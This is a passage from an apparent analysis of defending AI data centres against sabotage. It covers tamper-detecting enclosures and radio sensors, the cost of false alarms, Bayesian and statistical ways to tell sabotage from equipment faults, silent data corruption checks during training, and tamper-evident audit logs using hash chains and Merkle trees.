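In *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, Maringer and Hiller (2025) calculated what such enclosures need in theory. In one practical scenario, a higher security level of $2^{128}$ possible keys requires at least 459 measured values, more than three times as many as the foil provides. They also want the device to fail to recover the correct key less than once in a million attempts, or even once in a billion.

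If 100,000 accelerators each had a tamper-detecting enclosure and restarted together, a failure rate of one in a million per restart would give about a 10% chance that at least one legitimate machine locked itself. At one in a billion, the chance would be 0.01%. Petrie and Aarne add that computing the enclosure's key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running machine, so a designer would probably add faster sensors.

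### Radio waves inside a server

Meshes and foils have to fit closely around the electronics. Staat and colleagues wanted to protect a whole server, so they put two antennas inside its metal case. One transmits a signal, and the other receives it after it has bounced around the interior. Opening the lid, moving a cable or adding an object changes the received signal.

The system first records a reference strength $H_{0,k}$ at each of 500 frequencies, numbered *k*. Later it measures the strength $H_k$ again and calculates the difference at each frequency:

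$$d_k = 1 - \frac{2\,|H_k|\,|H_{0,k}|}{|H_k|^2 + |H_{0,k}|^2}$$

The result is 0 if nothing has changed, is 0.2 if the strength has doubled, and approaches 1 if the two strengths are very different. The system averages the differences and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

To test the system, the researchers had a robot lower thin metal needles through a grid of holes in the lid. They reasoned that a system able to detect a needle would certainly detect larger changes. In an empty metal box, the system detected needles only 0.1 millimetres thick. The researchers then ran a real server for ten days, with its fans on and its processors alternating between idle and full load, and used a needle 1 millimetre thick. Before the test, they recorded 300 normal measurements and discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most.

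With a laboratory instrument, the system detected the needle at 97% to 99% of 117 positions, without a false alarm. Radio chips costing less than $5 each detected it at 77% to 92%.

These results are impressive, but the test favoured the system in two ways. The needle could physically enter at 170 positions, and the 117 positions behind these results were all in the part of the case that the antennas covered well. If the system had missed the needle at the other 53, the laboratory instrument's detection rate would have been about 67%. The researchers also set the threshold above every normal reading in the same test, which ruled out false alarms. An owner has to choose a threshold in advance and keep using it as the seasons change, parts are repaired and fans age.

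A later experiment shows how much one fan can matter. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) tested a thinner needle at 250 positions in a desktop computer. They used a much narrower band of frequencies, which makes it easier to comply with radio regulations, and added a panel of 64 small computer-controlled reflectors.

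| Set-up | False alarms | Missed needles |
|---|---|---|
| Fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Fan on, same threshold | 83% | 7% |
| Fan on, higher threshold | 0% | 77% |
| Fan on, reflectors adjusted, same threshold | 2.4% | 20% |
| Fan on, reflectors adjusted, new threshold | 0% | 23% |

The first three rows are averages over random settings of the reflectors. Turning on the fan made the original threshold useless, and raising the threshold enough to stop the false alarms meant missing most of the needles. Adjusting the reflectors while the fan ran nearly eliminated this problem. Even so, a false-alarm rate of 2.4% per measurement would produce about 35 false alarms a day from one computer that measured once a minute.

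### False alarms across a whole site

A sensor that seems excellent in one cabinet can be a nuisance in 10,000. Suppose each sensor raises one false alarm a year, an illustrative figure that most owners of a single cabinet would accept. The site then has

$$\frac{10{,}000}{365} \approx 27 \text{ false alarms a day}$$

If a site has 10,000 tamper sensors on its cabinets and each gives an average of one false alarm a year, staff will have about 27 false alarms a day to check. At 20 minutes each, that is about nine hours of work a day. If one person a year really does tamper with a cabinet, staff will check about 10,000 false alarms for each real one, and they are unlikely to keep checking carefully. To reduce false alarms to one a week, each sensor would have to run for an average of 192 years without one.

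False alarms do more harm if the sensors also shut equipment down. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, one mistaken shutdown per GPU per year would mean an interruption about every five minutes, on top of ordinary failures. The training run would make little progress, as if it had been sabotaged.

Owners can match the response to the strength of the evidence. Staff might check a camera when one sensor triggers, but send guards when a door switch and a vibration sensor trigger together. This reduces labour but slows the response to an intruder whom only one sensor detects.

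### Enclosures for AI accelerators

Work on enclosures for AI accelerators in 2025 and 2026 has mostly been proposals. Petrie and Aarne describe an enclosure that would hold an accelerator and a small processor that monitors its use. A tamper-evident version would be enough to verify what the accelerator has done. Guaranteeing how it will be used in future would require a tamper-responsive version, because the owner might otherwise break the enclosure openly and keep using the accelerator.

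Heat makes an enclosure for an AI chip difficult to design. An accelerator such as Nvidia's B200 gives off as much as 1,200 watts. An enclosure that fits between the chip and its cold plate has to be very thin and conduct heat well. A larger one can contain the cold plate too, but then the coolant has to cross its wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest running the pipes through a protected opening, or keeping a closed loop of liquid inside and transferring its heat to a second loop at the wall.

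An enclosure could surround a single chip, a tray of several accelerators or a whole rack. Larger enclosures are easier to design because they don't have to fit a particular chip, but one breach exposes more hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years of work, and they want a usable result within one to three years. As a rough guess, owners might accept a 1% to 2% increase in cost, or 5% if regulations required it. For an eight-accelerator server that costs $500,000, 1% to 2% is $5,000 to $10,000.

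They also think governments can probably defeat the best current enclosures, although the cost per device is hard to estimate. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends combining several protections that check each other and can each trigger a response. It also notes that accelerators have a working life of only about three years, which limits how long a successful attack remains useful.

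Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspection can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras to check that none leave. A data centre's owner is in a better position than a foreign inspector because the owner can send staff to look at the hardware every day, but one of those staff may be the saboteur.

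Some accelerators also offer confidential computing, which isolates data and code from the rest of the machine and even from its owner. The chip can produce a signed statement of what software it is running, so a developer could check that nobody has replaced that software. The feature has been slow to reach the largest workloads. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes it as better suited to checks on a single GPU than to a full training run.

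Machines that use protected computing still need an enclosure. Research published in 2025 showed that physical access can undermine protected computing on commercial chips, and Thiergart and colleagues note that the manufacturers' threat models exclude physical attacks. A signed statement from a chip is therefore more convincing if there is also evidence that nobody has opened the machine.

### Repairs are the hardest case

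Staff at a large AI data centre open enclosures every day, but every method described so far relies on openings being unusual. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, one failure every 18 minutes means 80 a day. Many need only a restart. If, for illustration, a quarter of them require someone to open a machine, staff would open 20 enclosures a day, or 7,300 a year. Each opening would break a seal or trigger a sensor for a legitimate reason.

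A saboteur who works as a repair technician can open cabinets with permission. The seal shows that someone opened the cabinet and the repair record gives the reason, but neither shows what he did inside. He or a colleague then fits a new seal, which can reveal later openings but not anything he left behind. A radio-based system has the same weakness if staff record a new reference after the repair, because the reference will include any change he made.

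Petrie and Aarne recognise that maintenance can disguise tampering, and they recommend reducing the number of repairs and controlling technicians' access. One way to control access is to replace a faulty tray as a sealed unit. The technician in the hall never opens the tray, and other people repair it in a workshop, where they can test it before it returns. This moves the risk to the workshop, which is smaller and easier to supervise than a hall with thousands of racks.

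Another way is to leave broken accelerators where they are. Suppose a sealed rack holds 72 accelerators and each has a 5% chance of failing in a year. These figures are illustrative. The chance that at least one fails is

$$1 - 0.95^{72} \approx 0.98$$

so a rack that needs all 72 will almost certainly have to be open at some point in the year. If the rack can work with up to six failures, the chance that staff have to open it for a failed accelerator falls to about 7%. The owner pays for this with 8% of the rack's capacity. Pumps, cables and power supplies fail too, so the real figure would be higher. Petrie and Aarne add that spare capacity is easier to arrange in racks where every accelerator connects to a central switch than in grids where each one passes data to its neighbours.

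Some repairs will still require opening a cabinet in the hall. Before the cabinet is closed, someone other than the technician has to check the inside, and they must know the hardware well enough to recognise a part that doesn't belong. These checks take skilled staff away from other repairs.

### When the aim is to destroy

A seal adds very little against someone who wants to wreck equipment and doesn't care who finds out, because the damage is obvious without it. It also does nothing against a drone, or against a fire that starts elsewhere in the building. Tamper resistance is worth more in these cases if responders are already on their way.

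Some tamper responses would make sabotage easier. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an enclosure that erases the chip's secret keys when it detects tampering and can optionally disable the chip permanently. That makes sense under a treaty, where a disabled chip is better than one its owner can misuse. But a saboteur wants the chip disabled, and would only have to set off the sensor.

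Owners who fear sabotage more than theft should prefer sensors that raise an alarm and leave the hardware working. If they also have to protect a valuable model, they can let the sensors erase keys, provided they keep copies securely elsewhere. After a false or deliberately triggered alarm, they would then have to spend time restoring the keys but would not lose the accelerator.

Seals are more useful against covert sabotage than against open attack. When a pump or a power supply fails, a broken seal gives investigators a reason to consider sabotage as well as wear. Seals work best on equipment that staff rarely handle, such as spare parts in storage, valves that should stay in one position and electrical panels between inspections. Staff seldom have a legitimate reason to break these seals, so each unexplained break deserves attention. Seals may also deter an insider who knows that investigators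 will check a broken seal against the list of people on site.

Seals can also limit the cost of corrupted results. Suppose an inspector finds a server's seal broken a week after a colleague found it intact. If someone opened the server and altered it, he did so during that week, so checkpoints from before the earlier inspection are safe from that alteration. At the illustrative $100,000 an hour used earlier, going back that far loses the owner at most about $17 million of work. With monthly inspections, the loss could reach $72 million. An active fibre-optic seal would record the time of the opening, so the owner could return to the last checkpoint before it. Seals don't help if the saboteur changed the software over the network.

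## Telling sabotage from equipment failure

In covert sabotage, the operator sees the damage but mistakes it for a fault. This happened at first with USS Miami and at Maroochy, and briefly at Doel 4. A broken seal can lead the operator to suspect tampering, but most equipment has no seal, and most failures come from wear or defects.

### Comparing two explanations

Let *S* mean that a failure was sabotage, *F* that it was an ordinary fault, and *E* the evidence an investigator has found. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, gives

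$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(F \mid E)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(F)} \times \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid F)}$$

Here $P(S)/P(F)$ is the base rate, the number of deliberate failures for each ordinary one. The likelihood ratio, $P(E \mid S)/P(E \mid F)$, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the failure was deliberate than if it was ordinary.

Suppose a cooling pump has stopped at a site where one failure in 10,000 is deliberate. The table adds three pieces of evidence one at a time. All figures are illustrative.

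| Evidence | Chance if sabotage | Chance if fault | Likelihood ratio | Probability of sabotage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 0.01% |
| The pump failed on a dismissed worker's last shift | 0.5 | 0.02 | 25 | 0.25% |
| A separate sensor contradicts the control system's record | 0.3 | 0.01 | 30 | 7% |
| The pump has tool marks that no repair explains | 0.4 | 0.002 | 200 | 94% |

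Given the suspicious timing alone, the probability of sabotage is only one in 400, because ordinary faults are so much more common. An operator who confronted the worker on that evidence would almost certainly accuse an innocent person. A pump that appears to have worn out is hardly evidence either way, because a covert saboteur tries to make the damage look like wear.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation, which may not be true. If the worker did a hurried but honest repair on his last shift and forgot to record it, that would explain both the timing and the tool marks. The 0.02 for timing is also too low if the investigator went looking for a suspicious coincidence after the pump failed, because on a large site someone has usually just lost a job or quarrelled with a manager.

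Physical examination provides the strongest evidence in this example, but a repair crew can destroy that evidence by throwing the old pump away. Keeping failed parts until someone has looked at them is cheap. A full examination costs more, and the owner can decide when to pay for one. Suppose it costs $20,000 and would prevent a saboteur from causing a second failure, with the $12.3 million loss calculated earlier for a site with a spare part. At the base rate of sabotage, the expected saving is about $1,200, so the examination isn't worth paying for. Once the timing has raised the probability of sabotage to 0.25%, the expected saving is about $31,000, which is more than the examination costs. Examining a pump can therefore be justified long before the evidence is strong enough to suspect a particular person.

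### Twenty extra faults among 419

Ordinary equipment and software failures can hide sabotage. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training run for Llama 3 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, plus 47 planned ones for work such as firmware updates. Engineers attributed 148 of the unexpected interruptions to faulty GPUs, 72 to the GPUs' memory, 54 to software bugs, 35 to network switches or cables, and only three to power supplies.

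"The Llama 3 Herd of Models" reports that interruptions to training needed significant manual intervention only three times. Automated systems handled the rest, which kept the GPUs busy more than 90% of the time. In most cases, therefore, nobody may have looked for a cause beyond the failed component.

If faults occur independently at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the standard deviation is the square root of the expected number:

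$$\sigma = \sqrt{419} \approx 20.5$$

If a saboteur had caused 20 more interruptions in those 54 days, the total would have been 439, less than one standard deviation above the expected number. Chance alone would produce a total at least that high in about one such period in six, so nobody would have reason to investigate.

Breaking the total down by shift and area can make the same 20 faults stand out. Suppose, for illustration, that staff work three equal shifts, the cluster has 20 areas of equal size, and ordinary faults are spread evenly among them.

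| Where all 20 extra faults occur | Ordinary faults expected there | Standard deviation | Excess, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the cluster | 419 | 20.5 | 1.0 |
| On one shift | 140 | 11.8 | 1.7 |
| In one area | 21 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| In one area on one shift | 7 | 2.6 | 7.6 |

Breaking faults down by area and shift helps reveal sabotage because an individual saboteur usually works at particular times and can reach only part of the site. The extra faults therefore tend to be concentrated in a few of the 60 combinations, while ordinary faults are divided among all of them. This would not help if the extra faults were spread evenly over the cluster and the day.

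Grouping faults by cause can help in the same way. Salpekar and colleagues list 678 interruptions for a run on about 32,000 GPUs. Only two came from the cooling system, while 155 came from GPU memory, so five extra failures would be very noticeable in cooling but not in memory. Both papers list faults by component but not by place or time of day, so outsiders can't use the data to run the more powerful tests.

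### What it costs to look in 60 places

An investigator who checks 60 combinations of area and shift will probably find one that looks suspicious by chance. With seven faults expected in each, 13 or more would occur in a given combination only about 2.7% of the time. That sounds like a strict enough threshold, but the chance that at least one of the 60 reaches it with no sabotage at all is

$$1 - (1 - 0.027)^{60} \approx 0.80$$

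The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence in each comparison. Raising the threshold to 18 faults reduces the chance of a false finding anywhere on the site to about 2%. Twenty extra faults in one place would still exceed it, but if the saboteur caused only eight, the higher threshold would reduce the chance of detection from 83% to 17%. Each further division, such as by supplier or individual technician, adds comparisons and worsens this trade-off between false findings and missed sabotage.

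A better approach is to look for a suspicious pattern in one period and test it in the next. If night shifts in one area stand out in the spring, the investigator can check only that combination in the summer, with the lower threshold. This takes longer, and the saboteur may have stopped by then, but it avoids treating the coincidence that started the inquiry as proof.

Courts have wrongly treated shift patterns as evidence of deliberate harm. In 2003 a Dutch court sentenced Lucia de Berk, a nurse, to life in prison for murdering patients. A statistician had put the odds of so many deaths and emergencies happening on her shifts by chance at one in 342 million. Other statisticians found serious mistakes in the calculation, and a court acquitted her in 2010.

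### Ordinary faults also cluster

Ordinary faults often cluster, although the calculations so far treat them as independent. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 numerical errors at Meta to seven servers, an average of more than five per server. If every faulty machine produced five faults, the standard deviation of the fault count for one area on one shift would rise from 2.6 to about 5.9. Twenty extra faults there would then be 3.4 standard deviations above normal, instead of 7.6. Counting faulty machines instead of separate faults removes much of this problem. Moving a suspect server to another rack also helps, because the faults should continue there if the server is defective but stop if the cause was a bad power feed at the old rack.

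Performance can also vary with the time of day without any sabotage. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a daily variation of 1% to 2% in training speed, which Meta attributed to midday heat. An investigator comparing day and night shifts could mistake the effect of heat for sabotage.

Parts from one supplier may fail together because of a shared design flaw, a bad batch or faulty firmware. If the same parts also fail at other sites, a saboteur at one site is an unlikely explanation. But tampering at the factory would produce the same pattern, so the owner may still need to physically examine the parts to rule out sabotage.

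The expected number of faults is uncertain. Assuming eight GPUs per server, the Llama 3 run had about 3.8 unexpected interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 for the later run. An owner with 4,000 servers who relied on the Llama 3 rate would expect about 15 interruptions a day instead of nine, and might consider six extra interruptions a day normal.

Published rates for larger clusters disagree even more. At 2.3 failures a day per 1,000 servers, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail about every 50 minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues give 18 minutes for that size. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of failures on 504 GPUs, cites another estimate of roughly 30 minutes. *Minder* (Deng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of two faults a day per training task, on systems of up to thousands of machines. An owner should therefore take a cluster's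 baseline from that cluster, and update it when hardware or software changes.

### Stuxnet and readings that cannot be trusted

Statistics are little use if the saboteur controls the data. The Stuxnet malware, which researchers widely attribute to the United States and Israel, became public in 2010. It attacked the controllers of the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, and made the centrifuges run in ways that damaged them while operators' screens showed normal readings recorded earlier.

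When Stuxnet sabotaged Iran's centrifuges, the operators could see that the machines were breaking, but not why. Iran is thought to have replaced about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. The machines were already unreliable, and replacing up to 10% of them in a year was apparently normal. The damage was therefore hard to distinguish from a bad year of ordinary failures, and nobody outside Iran knows how many of the centrifuges Stuxnet broke.

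A normal reading is evidence that a machine is working properly only if an attacker cannot change the reading. The defence is a separate sensor with its own wiring, power and display. The control system may receive a copy of the readings, but nobody should be able to use that system to change the sensor or the original readings.

The separate sensor doesn't have to measure the same thing as the main one, because physical quantities constrain each other. In a liquid-cooled hall, nearly all the electrical power *P* becomes heat in the coolant. If $\dot m$ is the coolant's flow in kilograms per second and *c* is the heat needed to warm one kilogram by one degree, the coolant warms by

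$$\Delta T = \frac{P}{\dot m \, c}$$

For example, if a data hall draws 1,000 kilowatts and pumps 24 kilograms of cooling water a second, the water should leave about 10 °C warmer than it entered, because heating a kilogram of water by one degree takes about 4.2 kilojoules. If the control system shows normal flow and a rise of 10 °C, but separate thermometers show a rise of 20 °C and a separate meter confirms the power, then only about half the water is flowing and the control system's readings are wrong.

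When two sensors disagree, the most likely cause is still a faulty sensor. A third sensor helps to identify which one is wrong, and a reading that drifts slowly over months suggests that the sensor is ageing. As with tamper sensors, too many false alarms would teach staff to ignore them. The two sensors may also be less independent than they look, since one insider or one flaw could affect both if the same contractor calibrates them or they contain the same maker's software.

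### Flaws in backup-power and cooling controllers

In June 2026 the security company Claroty published flaws in two products used to run data centre power and cooling, Vertiv's network cards for battery backup systems and Trane's Tracer SC+ cooling controller. Both are widely deployed, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical HVAC and UPS Vulnerabilities Could Let Hackers Disrupt Data Centers*. Claroty warned in *New Research Reveals Vulnerabilities in Data Center Equipment* (2026) that attackers who fully exploited the flaws could cause costly downtime.

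The cooling flaws could have let an outsider take full control of a building management system without logging in, according to Security Boulevard's *Critical HVAC and UPS Vulnerabilities Could Disrupt Data Centers* (2026). Claroty worked with both manufacturers to patch the flaws. Facilities Dive reports that Vertiv recommends firmware updates for the affected cards.

SC Media's *New research reveals physical system vulnerabilities in data centers* presents Claroty's findings as a sign that criminals are turning to physical infrastructure. The findings don't support that by themselves, because a flaw in a product is not evidence that anyone has used it in an attack. Claroty also sells protection for this kind of equipment, but the manufacturers' patches are good evidence that the flaws were real.

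A shutdown ordered through a compromised controller could look like a power or cooling fault to staff in the hall, and the controller's own records might be false. Installing a security update closes the flaw that made this possible but doesn't show whether anyone has already used it. After an unexplained outage, the owner should save the controller's records before updating it and compare them with measurements from equipment that the controller doesn't operate.

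### Silent errors in accelerators

Silent errors are the hardest case because the machines keep running and may show no visible failure to investigate. Meta attributed six of the 419 Llama 3 interruptions to silent data corruption, but that figure can include only the errors somebody noticed.

Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, searched systematically for corrupted results during 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance. They found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, and only three incidents had caused a visible failure. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would have one about every 19 hours. Google estimated one incident every week or two while training its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). Ordinary defects are common enough that an operator who finds one corrupted result should initially suspect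 a faulty chip rather than sabotage.

Defective GPUs often lack the usual signs of hardware trouble. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Their error counters, clock speeds and temperatures looked normal, and the standard stress tests missed more than 60% of defective devices. About 40% of the faults appeared around a year after installation, which the manufacturer's analysis linked to gradual electrical wear. Wrong answers from a GPU that passed every test when new are therefore a poor reason to suspect tampering.

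Reproducing an error can help identify its cause, but a defective GPU may not repeat the error. When Zheng and colleagues reran the work that had exposed each fault, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million attempts. If healthy GPUs give the same wrong answer from the same inputs, the investigator can look beyond the original chip, at the software or the data. The cause could still be an honest mistake, such as the bug in the training software that Lei and colleagues' checks also caught.

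The errors that do the most lasting damage may be among the least visible. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced faults into small language models during training. Faults in the calculations that determine which earlier words the model attends to only modestly affected its loss, the measure of its error, at first. But among faults in the forward pass, when the model makes its predictions, these left the largest difference at the end of training. Watching for sudden jumps in the loss would miss many of these faults.

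### What repeated computation detects, and its price

Repeating a calculation and comparing the answers is the most direct way to find a silent error. Doing everything twice would ordinarily be very expensive, so researchers look for cheaper checks. Training consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. If $C = AB$, then adding up each row of *C* must give the same totals as multiplying *A* by the row totals of *B*:

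$$C\mathbf{1} = (AB)\mathbf{1} = A(B\mathbf{1})$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Computing the right-hand side takes far less work than repeating the multiplication. Rounding also causes small differences, so Lei and colleagues calculate the totals with extra precision and treat a mismatch only as a warning. The system later repeats the suspect calculation, when the GPU would otherwise be idle, and compares every bit of the results. Training software already calculates some intermediate results twice to save memory. Comparing these pairs takes little extra computation, and it found 12 of the 18 incidents.

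*SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, describes a method that runs every operation twice, partly in idle time. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, by Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), describes a method that repeats only the latest training step when an update to the model looks harmful. This limited the damage in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, but the trigger is less certain because silent corruption can also resemble harmless numerical noise.

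| Method | Extra computing time | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues, sample of calculations | 0.86% | Jobs of around 10,000 GPUs |
| Lei and colleagues, fuller checks | 1.6% to 2.4% on average | Up to 1,024 GPUs |
| Xia and colleagues, selected calculations | 1.65% to 6.76% | Two small models |
| Park and colleagues, every operation twice | 3% to 14% | Up to 32 GPUs |
| Zheng and colleagues, comparison after every operation | 684% | Diagnosis of known faults |

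The last method is for finding which operation went wrong, not for everyday training. Even for that purpose it has a drawback, because adding so many measurements made the errors on two defective GPUs less frequent.

At the illustrative $100,000 an hour used earlier, checks with an overhead of 0.86% would cost about $7.5 million a year. They would pay for themselves if they prevented one ten-day corruption, which would cost $24 million, about every three years. Running everything twice, at an overhead of 14%, would cost about $123 million a year and would have to prevent about five such corruptions a year. Since chip defects are frequent on large clusters, an owner can justify the cheaper checks without assuming that anyone will attempt sabotage.

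These checks are designed to catch faulty hardware, so they miss some deliberate corruption. If someone has altered the training data or the software, both calculations use the same altered material and produce the same wrong answer. Comparing copies of the model can also miss corruption. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes regular checks that all copies are identical, which caught errors from defective GPUs. But a wrong gradient that has entered the combined correction changes every copy equally, so the copies still match. To find altered software or data, the owner has to compare them with a trusted version that the person who made the change could not access.

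## Access records and audit logs

An investigator who finds unexplained tool marks on a pump will want to know who has been near it. Data centres keep many records that can help, including audit logs, which list who did what in time order so that someone can check later. People tend to conclude more from each kind of record than it supports.

### What each record proves

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
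|---|---|---|
| Badge reading | A badge opened a door at a certain time | Who carried it, who else came in, and what they did |
| Visitor and escort log | Staff signed a visitor in and someone took charge of him | Whether the escort watched throughout and understood what he saw |
| Key record | Someone took a key and returned it | Which locks he opened with it |
| Repair order | Someone approved a job and the technician reported it done | Whether he did that job, and only that job |
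| Parts inventory | Where a part was when someone last scanned it | Whether anyone has altered it since |
| Equipment log | What a machine's sensors or software registered | What caused it, and whether the reading was true |

A badge record is better evidence of who was there if the door also checks something that a colleague cannot borrow. Microsoft requires two-factor authentication with biometrics, such as a fingerprint, to go past the entrance of its data centres. NIST's *Guidelines for the Use of PIV Credentials in Facility Access*, written for US government buildings, advises agencies to match their card checks to the risk. None of these checks helps if a dismissed worker's badge still works, as Muneeb Akhter's network connection did after his dismissal.

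One log entry may also cover two people. *Leveraging Physical Access Logs to Identify Tailgating* (Cheh, Thakore and colleagues, 2019) notes that access logs miss some of the movement in a building, partly because people follow each other through doors. According to AWS's *Data Center Controls*, the company's server rooms have alarms for anyone who enters without authenticating or leaves without badging out. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for vestibules with two interlocking doors and sensors that detect a second person.

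Visitors are harder to trace. At Microsoft, an escorted visitor's badge opens no doors, so an investigator has to work out the visitor's route from the escort's badge records. The visitor log also depends on what the escort notices. An escort who knows little about cooling may honestly report that a contractor serviced a pump, when an engineer would have noticed something odd.

Repair orders and inventories depend on what staff enter. Microsoft's *Datacenter architecture and infrastructure* requires a maintenance ticket for work on any equipment. The company also tags and scans each new asset and compares each delivery with its order ticket. An investigator can use these records to find a part that does not belong in a cabinet, but not to detect a change inside an authorised part.

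### Hash chains

On an ordinary computer, an administrator can edit an old log entry and leave no obvious trace. A hash chain makes such edits visible by using a hash function, which turns any text into a short string called a digest. The same text always gives the same digest, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly find another text with the same digest.

In a hash chain, the computer calculates each entry's digest from the entry and the digest before it. If $D_j$ is the text of entry *j*, *H* is the hash function and $Y_0$ is an agreed starting value, then

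$$Y_1 = H(Y_0, D_1), \quad Y_2 = H(Y_1, D_2), \quad Y_3 = H(Y_2, D_3)$$

Suppose someone later changes the badge number in the first of three entries from 417 to 388. The digests in the table are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original digest | Digest after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 01:48, badge 417 enters hall 3 | a3f1 | 5d08 |
| 2. 02:05, badge 522 enters hall 3 | 77c0 | 1b94 |
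| 3. 02:31, badge 417 leaves hall 3 | e92b | c46e |

Altering entry 1 also changes the correct digests for entries 2 and 3, even though nobody touched those entries. If the person who altered entry 1 left the stored digests alone, anyone who recalculates them will find a mismatch. But the calculation needs no secret, so the same person can recalculate all three digests and replace the stored ones, and the chain will then look sound.

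The owner can fix this by giving the latest digest to a second party. Anyone who holds "e92b" can detect a change to any of the three entries, and one digest would work just as well for three million entries. The second party doesn't need to see the entries, so the owner can use an outside company without telling it who came to work.

### Keys that change after every entry

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, added a secret to the hash chain. Their design dates from the late 1990s, and one of the uses they name is a record of people entering and leaving a secured area. It works as follows:

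1. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere share a secret key, $A_1$.
2. For each entry, the logging machine calculates an authentication code, $Z_j = \text{MAC}_{A_j}(Y_j)$. Only someone who has the key $A_j$ can produce it.
3. The machine then calculates the next key, $A_{j+1} = H(A_j)$, and permanently erases the old one.

An intruder who takes over the machine after the third entry finds $A_4$. He can't work backwards to $A_1$, $A_2$ or $A_3$, so he can't forge codes for the earlier entries. The trusted machine still has $A_1$ and can calculate every later key to check the log. Cryptographers call this kind of log forward-secure. Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging* credits Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee with first defining the property.

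The protection depends on when the intruder gained control. An administrator who was there when the log began could have copied $A_1$, and could then rewrite any entries the trusted machine had not yet received.

### Merkle trees

To check one entry in a hash chain, an auditor may have to go through a very large number of others. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining digests in pairs. With four entries whose digests are $h_1$ to $h_4$, the top digest, or root, is

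$$R = H\big(H(h_1, h_2),\, H(h_3, h_4)\big)$$

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the log's keeper supplies the entry, $h_4$ and $H(h_1, h_2)$. The auditor calculates the root from these and compares it with the root already on file. Doubling the number of entries adds one digest to the proof, so a proof for a log with 80 million entries contains about 27 digests.

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach built a log that could prove it contained a given entry with 3 kilobytes of data. A classic hash chain might need 800 megabytes for a log of the same size. They also showed how the log's keeper can give a similarly short proof that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. According to Nordberg's *Auditable logs?* (2014), Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses Merkle trees in the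 way Crosby and Wallach describe.

Crosby and Wallach's prototype was fast enough for door records. If a site has 40,000 badge readings a day (an illustrative figure), the prototype could have processed a day's readings in 23 seconds on a single processor core.

Crosby and Wallach's design assumes that the log's keeper may be completely dishonest, so it needs at least one honest auditor, and auditors have to compare the roots they receive in case the keeper shows them different versions of the log. Crosby and Wallach also stress that tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log.

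### False, missing and deleted entries

All these methods protect an entry from the moment the computer writes it. If a technician reports that he replaced a fan when he did something else, the hash chain preserves his false report. Schneier and Kelsey accept that once an attacker controls a machine, it will record whatever he wants.

The methods also cannot protect an event that never reaches the log. Badge records miss a person who follows a colleague through a door, and a dead sensor records nothing. An overloaded server can also lose entries from the log of its own activity. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, tested several logging systems under heavy load, and the existing ones lost between 31% and 98% of the data. An auditor would find no mismatch, because the lost events never had digests. The researchers' own system, Nitro, lost almost nothing.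 They also designed the comparison, so an independent test would be useful, but the losses are too large to ignore. Doors generate far fewer events than busy servers, so they are much less likely to overload a log.

The newest entries are vulnerable until a copy leaves the site. If someone deletes entry 3 in the example, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. Schneier and Kelsey expected the trusted machine to detect deletions when it next received the log, but Ma and Tsudik object that it cannot detect missing entries at the end unless it knows how many there should be. The logging machine has already erased the key needed to continue from entry 2, so nobody can add a valid replacement for entry 3 and the log has to end at entry 2. The shortened log will look suspicious only if someone expected more entries.

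Ma and Tsudik's solution is a single running code that covers the whole log and replaces its predecessor after every entry. Someone who deletes the last entries no longer has a code that matches the rest. Nitro also saves intermediate codes, so that an auditor can tell more precisely where the log changed, and encrypts them so that an intruder cannot reuse an old one. These designs reveal that entries are missing but cannot restore them. If the missing entry was the only record of who entered the hall, the investigator knows that someone tampered with the log but cannot tell from it who entered.

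A simpler precaution is for each door controller to write an entry every minute, even when nothing has happened. Ma and Tsudik reject regular entries as a poor use of a general logging machine's resources, but 1,440 short entries a day would hardly burden a door controller. If copies also leave the site every minute, a saboteur can delete at most about a minute of history. AWS similarly logs staff access to its computer systems, using software on each machine that quickly sends events to a central log run by the security team, which gets an alert if the software stops.

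### Comparing independent records

Reconciliation means comparing records that different people or systems produced to find events that appear in one but not another. It is the main defence against false and missing entries, because a saboteur would have to make several records agree.

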